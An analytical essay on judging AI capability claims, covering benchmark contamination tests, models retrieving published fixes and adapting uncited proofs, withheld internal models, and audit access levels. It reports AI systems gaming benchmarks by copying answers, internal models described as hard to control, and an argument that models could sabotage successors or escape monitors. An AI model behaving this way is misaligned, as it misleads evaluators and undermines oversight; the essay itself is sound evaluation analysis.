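If 50 blocks have a mean difference of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1, *t* is about 2.8, and chance would produce a value that high less than once in 200 tries.

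To see whether the test works, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets included at least ten times, with *p*-values below one in ten billion, but missed the three included once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues found little evidence of contamination in five existing models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The most suspicious result, a *p*-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, was only slightly below the threshold of about 0.00125 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, given that they had made about 40 comparisons. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the same test on multilingual benchmarks, found contamination in every model it tried except one. Some of those results may be false alarms. If a file puts questions about the same passage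 next to each other, for example, any competent model will assign a higher probability to the published order. Oren and colleagues had to set aside 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, because their contamination test flagged them in models that couldn't have seen them.

The test is of little use on most closed models today because it needs the model's probability for text that the tester supplies, and closed APIs rarely return that. It also misses paraphrased or translated questions and copies the developer has shuffled. A positive result shows that the model was trained on the benchmark, but not how much that raised its score.

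### Changing the questions

Testers can also alter a known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, then measure how far the score falls. This works through any interface. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a coding benchmark called DeepSWE.

| Share of tasks solved | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
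|---|---|---|
| Original version | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Altered version | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Fall in points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

With only 89 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points. The drops in score are probably real, but the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

An altered task may also be harder than the original. A tester can check this with a model that finished training before the original tasks appeared. If that model lost 10 points, familiarity would explain only about 6 points of Kimi's 15.8-point drop. Even those 6 points wouldn't prove that Kimi had seen these tasks, because training on many similar ones can have the same effect.

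*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much contamination has inflated scores on bug-fixing benchmarks. Among the ten best submissions to each benchmark, the relative drop in score was up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages. (A relative drop of 11.8% would take a score of 70% to about 62%.) The Multi-SWE-bench submissions used older models, which may explain part of the difference. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average drop was about 20% for easy bugs and 40% for medium ones, so models seem to rely more on memory when a task is harder. When several scaffolds (the software around a model) used the same model, their drops on Multi-SWE-bench differed by at most 3.3 percentage points, which suggests that the problem lies in the model rather than the scaffold.

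Another possible sign of recall is that a model states grading rules missing from the task. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, without giving any vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Harmony textbooks give typical ranges, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But K3.1 Pro listed unstated rules on 34 of 66 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on only 6, although it had presumably learned some harmony too. In an earlier study that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed the hidden rule.

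### Using questions the model can't have seen

A problem that first appeared after a model's training ended can't be in its training data. The tester can therefore compare the model's scores on problems from before and after that date. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 older problems and 55 of 100 newer ones. The difference is 15 points, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 6.8 points,

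so luck is an unlikely explanation. The newer problems could still be harder, or they could be old problems in new words. With a closed model, the tester also has to take the developer's word for when training ended, including any later rounds of fine-tuning.

A benchmark's date cutoff stops protecting against recall once models train on later data. EffiBench-X, a benchmark of efficient programming, uses only problems released after October 2023, so its cutoff doesn't help with a model trained on data from 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* concludes that only benchmarks with dated, held-out or newly written problems offer any protection against such models.

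Unpublished problems are safer, because testers don't have to rely on the developer's stated training dates. They are also expensive, and testers can use each one only once, since a developer may keep whatever they send to its API. For the second batch of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through services that promised to retain no data. They left ChatGPT 5.5 Pro out of the preliminary trials because it wasn't available on those terms. They also dropped one candidate problem when a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another when a model's search turned up a paper that nearly answered it.

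Keeping a test off the web doesn't help if the developer has a copy. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write the 300 problems that formed the core of FrontierMath, and received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the problems.

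Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company can gain from having a test without training on it, for instance by choosing whichever version of a model scores best. Epoch responded by setting aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and by stating publicly what OpenAI could see. A model that did much worse on those 50 than on the others would look suspicious. This check is rather weak, because for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap would have to be around 13 percentage points to stand out from chance. OpenAI also still received the questions, and could have hired mathematicians to answer them.

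### When the system looks the answer up

None of these precautions helps if the system can search for a published answer. Cursor, the company behind Composer 2, examined how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of deriving one.

A system that looks up an answer may still be able to solve the task without it. While preparing the cleaned-up version of the same benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so it had needed the copy in about a third of the cases. On the final version, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks with no access to the web. It could not have searched for the solutions, but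 it may have memorized them in training, because the original repairs are public.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, mistook search results for new solutions when he announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs*, 2026). GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Weil deleted the post.

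Futurism's *Do the Math* dismissed the work as copying "someone else's homework", which is a little unfair. Finding a forgotten solution written in different terminology is useful to mathematicians, and the person who maintained the list had evidently failed to find this one. But the discovery was almost no evidence of whether GPT-5 could solve a problem nobody had solved.

### New proofs from old ideas

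The problems in the second batch of First Proof had no published answers, but Problem 2 closely resembled one that its contributor, the Brown University mathematician Richard Schwartz, had already solved and published. Three of the four AI systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting the published proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and reused its labels (*T*, *B*, *D* and *H*) without citing it. A scaffold from UCLA cited two older papers but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background to a different part of its argument. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a person who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

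The shared labels make coincidence very unlikely, but they don't show whether the proof came from a model's training or from a copy of the paper that a system fetched during the test. The adaptation was not trivial, since GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had all failed the problem in 30-minute trials a month earlier. The results are good evidence that the three systems can adapt a known argument to a similar problem, and much weaker evidence about how they would do on problems where no similar argument is known.

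Other solutions departed further from known work. One system solved Problem 5, on random processes, with an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. On Problem 3, in probability, ProofCouncil settled an extra family of cases with an apparently new argument. Its solution didn't identify its main tool as an instance of a well-known conjecture, and so didn't use a published result that would have extended the answer. This omission is mild evidence that ProofCouncil wasn't following a paper.

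Referees found missing or wrong citations in 23 of the 39 submissions, including eight of ChatGPT's ten. Poor citation can't show which proofs are borrowed, because a model won't cite an idea's source if it rediscovered the idea or if it learned the idea in training without retaining the source.

Many of the best recent AI proofs are partly borrowed and partly new. In August 2026, when OpenAI published ten proofs of long-open problems, Bloom called them "big news". A computer had checked every step, but such checks don't show whose ideas a proof contains. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. The one on packing balls in high dimensions depended on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. OpenAI's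 announcement had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and the company later corrected it. The theorems were still new, but anyone predicting how the model will do on another open problem should ask whether the literature already contains most of the ideas needed.

### The sources of the Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof was verified in Lean, a proof-checking language, so its correctness isn't in doubt, but there is a dispute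 about where its ideas came from.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working together privately on the same question. They had already proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had used several companies' models and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI replied that the model hadn't looked up user data, but didn't answer the question about training. "I do not know whether our data was used," Buckmaster wrote, adding that this was not an accusation.

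OpenAI says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it became public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. In its announcement, the company called an influence through training unlikely but added that "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. A day later, it told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

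The second statement is stronger but narrower. The first covered both mathematicians' use of all OpenAI's products, while the second covers one person's prompts to one product over two months and doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. The two months do include August, when by Buckmaster's account the pair made their main breakthrough.

Comparing the proofs doesn't settle whether OpenAI's system was reasoning or recalling. According to the company's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, the system solved a different version of the Euler problem, with no outside force, by completely different means. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the system's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. But Quanta Magazine writes that both teams relied heavily on a public strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.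 OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web, and the company had assigned some of them to the versions of the problem that allow an outside force. Two teams that read the same papers could easily end up with similar proofs.

Nobody disputes that a rumour influenced OpenAI, which began its effort on 1 September after hearing that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Even without mathematical detail, the rumour was a useful hint about where to use a great deal of computing.

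To rule out the indirect route, an outsider would need to know which user data went into the model and when. The dates alone don't exclude the August drafts, because OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and switched to a newer version during the effort. The pair's account settings would matter too, because OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. As TNW observes, researchers currently have to trust the lab about whether these tools are safe to use on unpublished work.

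Whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas reached the model through training matters less for judging its capability than for assigning credit. They had not solved the full problem, so their drafts can't have contained the finished proof, and OpenAI's system also solved a version of the Euler problem that they had not. Even if the model had learned some of their ideas, it would still have had to do a lot of original mathematics. But its success would then be weaker evidence of how it would do on a problem that no expert had recently been working on with OpenAI's tools.

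## Judging claims about unreleased models

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it uses internally but has not released. Nobody outside the company could give the model a new problem, compare it with a public one or test it for memorised answers. Outsiders could only read the proof and OpenAI's account of how the model had found it, and the account requires much more trust than the proof.

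A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. If a computer has checked it, a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. In October 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A number theorist can read those nine lines and leave the rest to the proof checker.

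Those nine lines don't show whether a mathematician steered the model, whether it is any good outside number theory, how many other problems it failed to solve, or what the failures cost. To support a claim of autonomy, a company would have to publish its prompts and transcripts. It would need results on varied problems chosen in advance to support a claim of generality. It would have to count its failures to report a success rate, and any cost estimate should include what it spent on them.

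### Six results and what the companies disclosed

| Result | Attempts and failures | Computing | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | One of six problems unsolved; no count of attempts | "Hours" of thinking | No help during the test |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | An unstated number of other problems | Success rates at several budgets, for this problem only | None, according to OpenAI |
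| Ten proofs, August 2026 | No count | About $2,000 for all ten | Staff helped write up the proofs |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | All open Millennium Prize problems and a few others | 130 billion output tokens | Staff moved agents between problems and passed on findings |
| 372 problems, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems tried | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Prompts for ten results |
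| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | One earlier failure, reported in August | Not reported | A mathematician worked with Claude |

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools, and former medallists graded its answers. OpenAI published the solutions, so anyone could check the mathematics, but it was harder to check the test conditions or a researcher's statement that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". OpenAI didn't explain its new techniques and didn't plan to release the model for several months.

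The best public model tested on the same problems had scored only 13 points, so some scepticism was reasonable. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that the model had also solved five of the six problems. The solutions had been online for four months by then, so this is weaker evidence than a fresh exam would have been. It still suggests that OpenAI had described an ability that public models would soon have.

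The May 2026 result concerned Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) described the model as general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof but could not check that description.

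OpenAI tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and didn't say how many. It did measure how often its models solved the unit-distance problem with different amounts of computing, which is more than most announcements offer. But it chose that problem because a model had already solved it, so the results can't show how the model would do on the others.

A public model did something comparable within two months. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials, and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it. Their own benchmark of 68 open problems provides more systematic evidence. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them without human guidance.

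OpenAI was unusually open about how it directed the Navier–Stokes effort. By its account, staff asked some groups of agents to prove a version of the problem and others to disprove one. Nearly 100 agents then solved the related Euler problem in about 50 hours. Staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents that had received this help found the answer 88 hours after the first agents started.

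OpenAI says that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the staff may have contributed no mathematics. But they decided how to allocate the computing, and they chose well. A system that made those decisions itself might have kept most of its agents on problems it couldn't solve.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs may have been very different, since it doesn't pay retail prices and the model wasn't Astra.

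OpenAI called the internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The Rundown AI notes that no controlled comparison established the size of the advantage. The proof can't establish it either, because OpenAI hasn't reported giving Astra 10,000 agents, 88 hours and the same guidance. Few outsiders could afford to run that test. The internal model is probably better, but the announcement doesn't separate the effect of the new model from that of an enormous budget.

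Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how differently one company can treat two results. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Anthropic (2026) reported in August that Claude had failed to prove it but had raised a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. The company published detailed transcripts and said that Claude was sceptical at first and needed "some encouraging prompts".

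In November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an unreleased research version of Claude. Alpöge published millions of lines of Lean and wrote of having found the proof "working with Claude", according to Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and there was no conventional paper yet. Dupré does not mention the prompts, the computing bill or the number of attempts.

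"Working with Claude" could describe anything from a few words of encouragement to months of joint research. Alpöge is a number theorist, so a company that rented the same model without such an expert might get much less from it. This doesn't affect the proof, but it means readers can't tell from the announcement whether AI can now do this kind of work alone.

### What ten successes mean

The ten proofs of August 2026 are the best example of a missing failure count. Their price was also misunderstood. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives roughly $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems". That covers all ten proofs, or about $200 each, but Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each one.

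OpenAI based the $200 figure on the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the same tokens cost about twice as much at GPT-6 Astra's prices, which would bring the total to around $4,000. It is also unclear from the announcement whether "needed to find solutions" covers failed attempts at these ten problems. The figure almost certainly excludes money spent on problems that the model never solved.

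OpenAI called the ten "a selection" and didn't say how many problems it had tried. In September a mathematics blogger, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated a rumour that it had tried around 500. Nobody has confirmed this. The table shows how much the number of problems tried matters, assuming that OpenAI spent $200 on each one, solved or not.

| Problems tried | Success rate | 95% range for the true rate | Cost per success |
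|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% | $200 |
| 100 | 10% | 5% to 18% | $2,000 |
| 500 | 2% | 1% to 4% | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | $20,000 |

The ten theorems are equally true in every row, but they would be evidence of very different abilities. A mathematician with a similar problem should expect the model to succeed if it solved all ten problems it tried, but to fail if it tried 1,000. In the second case, the published problems would also be unrepresentative, since they would be the 1% that were easiest for the model. Some may have needed only a small change to a known method that people had overlooked. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can be true even of famously difficult problems.

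A low success rate can still be impressive. When a proof checker rejects the failures automatically, nobody has to read them. And $20,000 is a modest price for settling a mathematical question that has been open for a decade. In a controlled test, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000 per solved problem. That happens to match the row for 500 problems, though the two sets of problems and the prices differ.

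Adamczewski and Bloom kept trying their 68 problems with larger budgets and different settings, and spent more than $220,000 in all. GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. It failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems. Its success rate therefore seems to depend mostly on which problems are on the list, and much less on luck. A company that reports a success rate should also explain how it chose the problems.

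OpenAI did say how many problems it had given the model for its next large release. On 6 October 2026 it published papers on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000, which makes the rate about 9%. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI itself classified only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. When they wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

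OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed problems took as long as solved ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each result it published. The average also doesn't apply to the collection's most famous result, about zeros above 7/8, because OpenAI found it by a different procedure. A reader could easily miss this and conclude that three hours of computing produced that result.

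This release is still much more informative than the one in August. Its main gap is that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much direction the model needed for the other 362.

### When a company says a model is too dangerous to release

A company that withholds a model for safety is claiming that the model can do something harmful, that people can't already do the same thing with public tools, and that keeping the model private will help. Outsiders can often test the first two claims without the weights.

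In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a passable imitation of a news article. OpenAI first released a much smaller version, then published larger ones in stages, ending with the full model in November.

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, the case for withholding it had weakened. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and released a model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, and the half-sized version that was already public scored 6.72. OpenAI said at the release that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

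People now often cite GPT-2 as an example of hype, which is only partly fair. OpenAI presented the staged release as an experiment, and its general worry about cheap machine-written text looks more justified today than it did in 2019. But OpenAI overestimated how much this model added to what people could already do.

Anthropic's April 2026 claim about Claude Mythos Preview was easier to test. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

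The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This gave outside confirmation that Anthropic's model could carry out a long attack that earlier models couldn't finish. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result didn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

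The security company AISLE questioned whether the model was so special. It showed code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised to small, cheap models, including open-weight ones. Several of them spotted the same flaws. AISLE concluded that the advantage lay more in the system around a model than in the model.

However, AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and only one contains a serious flaw. Two models always recognise the flaw, but one also raises false alarms on 10% of the sound functions and the other on 0.1%. The first will flag about 1,000 functions and the second about 11. If a tester shows each model only the flawed function, both get a perfect score.

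AISLE's argument is stronger when software can easily remove false alarms, for instance by running each suspected attack to see if it works. A weak model in a good scaffold might then be enough. The small-model test shows that part of the skill was already widespread, but not that a small model could have searched a whole operating system and found the flaws.

Later releases provided more evidence. Within weeks, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 completed the institute's simulated attack in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, there is little difference between two successes and three. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, but with its cybersecurity filter on.

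Unlike GPT-2, Mythos Preview had a dangerous ability that an outside tester could confirm. But Anthropic's lead over public models on that test was short. That lead could still justify withholding the model, because a few weeks is long enough to fix a lot of software. But it means "too dangerous to release" described the situation in April, and readers shouldn't have taken it as evidence that Anthropic was years ahead.

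Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography and published some of the prompts. Willison (2026) quotes several, including "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The model worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of about $100,000, and the human mostly told it to keep going and to find something worth publishing. Published prompts let readers judge a model's autonomy directly. In this case, the person helped by supplying persistence and standards, but apparently contributed few technical ideas.

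### Hype or a hidden lead

Some critics think that secrecy mainly feeds hype. AI companies profit when investors and customers expect something extraordinary, and they decide which results to publish. A company can try a model on thousands of problems, announce only the successes and describe the model in terms that nobody outside can test. People can find and share a released model's mistakes, but they can't do this with an internal model, so its reputation rests on its best work. The o3 preview gives this argument some support, because the version customers received months later scored much lower.

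On this view, even warnings can be advertising, because an employee who says a model is too powerful to release is also saying that the company has built something very powerful.

The opposite view is that secrecy hides a growing lead, and the best evidence for it is mathematical. The ten proofs, the Navier–Stokes solution and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis all have versions in Lean that a computer can check, and all came from models that the public couldn't use at the time. Public models released later tended to support the earlier announcements. Companies also don't have to announce their best results, and they have reasons to keep quiet about abilities that would alarm governments or help rivals. The published successes therefore show the minimum that internal models can do.

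Some of the evidence is also embarrassing to the companies, so it is unlikely to be advertising. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Mills's report, which Axios published on 24 November 2026, is the most direct evidence of a current gap. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer thought their companies could release them safely. Some believed researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training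 new models.

The sources are anonymous, and people who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is no more precise than "significantly more capable". But two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one, and the companies don't deny in their quoted replies that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

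The two views are compatible. The record is good evidence that internal models have been ahead of public ones, and sceptics should concede this. But a few spectacular successes can't measure the size of that lead, and they are poor evidence of how reliably the models work or how much help they need.

### How long the public waits

The dates of past announcements give rough estimates of the delay between internal and public models.

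| Model | Earliest date used here | Public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Mythos-class Claude | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 | About 2 months or more |
| Astra | OpenAI published the ten proofs on 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 33 days |
| The Navier–Stokes model | In use by 1 September 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 | At least 12 weeks |

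The delays aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4's delay starts at the end of training, while Astra's starts at an announcement, when OpenAI must already have had the model for a while. The public version may also differ from the internal one. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as new in early September, but the ten proofs had come from "an internal version of Astra", and OpenAI could have changed the model in between. Fable 5 comes with filters, so the public got only part of what Anthropic's partners had.

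The estimates still suggest a delay of months rather than years. That sounds reassuring, but a delay in months doesn't determine how far apart two models are in ability. Suppose testers measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, and that this length doubles every *D* months. If the public is *L* months behind, the best internal model can complete tasks that are

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as long as those the best public model can manage. With a constant delay of three months, the gap depends entirely on the speed of progress.

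| Task length doubles every | Internal model's advantage after a three-month delay |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

In the first row, someone who has used the public model has a good idea of what the internal one can do, but by the last row their experience is three doublings out of date. A task eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as valuable or as dangerous, but the same reasoning applies to any measure on which models improve faster than before. On a test where models gain two points a month, a three-month delay leaves the public model six points behind the internal one. If models start gaining ten points a month, the same delay leaves it 30 points behind.

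The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects progress to speed up and release delays to grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) points out that releasing a model takes a lot of work that does little to improve it at AI research, such as building filters and interfaces, arranging secure hosting, dealing with lawyers and training the model for ordinary jobs like making slides. A company that believes it is close to superintelligence may decide that its staff should work on other things. It may also fear that each release will bring political trouble, especially if the model can replace another group of workers. If the delay grew from three months to six while the doubling time fell from four months to two, the advantage would rise from 1.7 times to 8.

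Patel's remedy, published on 2 December 2026, amends a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a newly trained model to help develop a stronger one. Patel would require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way.

Under this rule, a company could still keep a model private, but it would have to release the model before using it to build the next one. So the public would be at most about one generation behind any model a company was using to build its successor. The rule would not limit how large a jump one generation could be.

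Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous inside the company, where it could sabotage its successor's training or leave itself ways to escape. Patel adds that if the company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model.

This argument is strong for models that might act against their developers, but weaker for models that are dangerous because of their users. A model could follow its developer's instructions perfectly and still help a terrorist who found a way around its filters. A company can vet a few hundred researchers but not hundreds of millions of customers. Patel describes the problems of public release as a subset of those a company must solve before letting a model build its successor, but defending against huge numbers of determined strangers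 seems to be an exception.

Patel's rule would also give outsiders less information than it first appears to. Patel would let companies release a version that refuses to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to speed up their own work. Patel also accepts Fable's release as enough for a company to use Mythos internally. The public could then spend 90 days testing the model's writing, mathematics and programming without seeing how well it builds other models, which is the ability that would do most to widen the gap. Someone with access inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, would have to measure that ability and confirm that the model doing the company's research was the one it had released.

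## What each level of access lets an evaluator verify

An evaluator inside an AI company can confirm only what the company lets them examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument in detail. As far as the public knew at the time, most outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box, meaning auditors could send inputs and read outputs but see nothing in between. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability of each token. White-box access lets the auditor fine-tune the model and examine everything inside it, including its weights and its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). Outside-the-box access covers records about the model, such as training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

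White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights but not a list of its training data. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, only outside-the-box access lets an auditor evaluate that data.

Each row in this table assumes that the evaluator also has the access in the rows above it. "Internal capability" means what the company's best unreleased model can do.

| Access | Score | Scaffold's contribution | Contamination | Identity of the deployed model | Internal capability |
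|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Checkable for one date and one set of settings | Only for scaffolds the evaluator adds | Indirect signs | Changes since an earlier test | Developer's word |
| Full reasoning traces | Also shows some copying and guessing | Some hidden tool use | Stronger signs | Nothing new | Developer's word |
| Versions without safeguards | Also the score without filters | The filters' effect | Nothing new | Nothing new | Developer's word |
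| Fine-tuning | Also the score after extra training | Nothing new | Nothing new | Nothing new | Developer's word |
| Weights and activations | Repeatable on the evaluator's own machines | What the bare model does alone | Can prove some, can't rule it out | Checkable with attestation | Developer's word |
| Training records, logs and staff | Also attempts and unpublished failures | Every component | Searchable, if the records are complete | Server logs | Checkable, if the company shows all its models |

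Companies don't have to grant access in this order. An evaluator may interview staff and read internal documents without having access to the weights. A company can also let outsiders test a model it hasn't released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning traces. API access is enough to test such a model, but not to confirm that the company has no more capable model.

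### Testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Its advantage is that the auditor tests the system people actually use. An evaluator with only Fable 5's weights would never notice that Anthropic's filters were sending biology questions to Opus 4.8.

The results can go out of date quickly, though. Michaelov and colleagues cite tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the versions that OpenAI served in March 2023 and those it served three months later differed by as much as 60% in how well they recognised prime numbers. They know of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping it available and assures users that it will honour both commitments.

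Outside tests are also bad at finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one in a million ordinary requests, 10,000 random test requests have about a 1% chance of revealing it. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Full reasoning traces show part of how the model reached its answer. If a trace includes a bug report's number recalled from memory, or a search for the hidden tests, the model's score probably overstates how well it would do on new problems. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence that the score is accurate, because a trace can leave things out.

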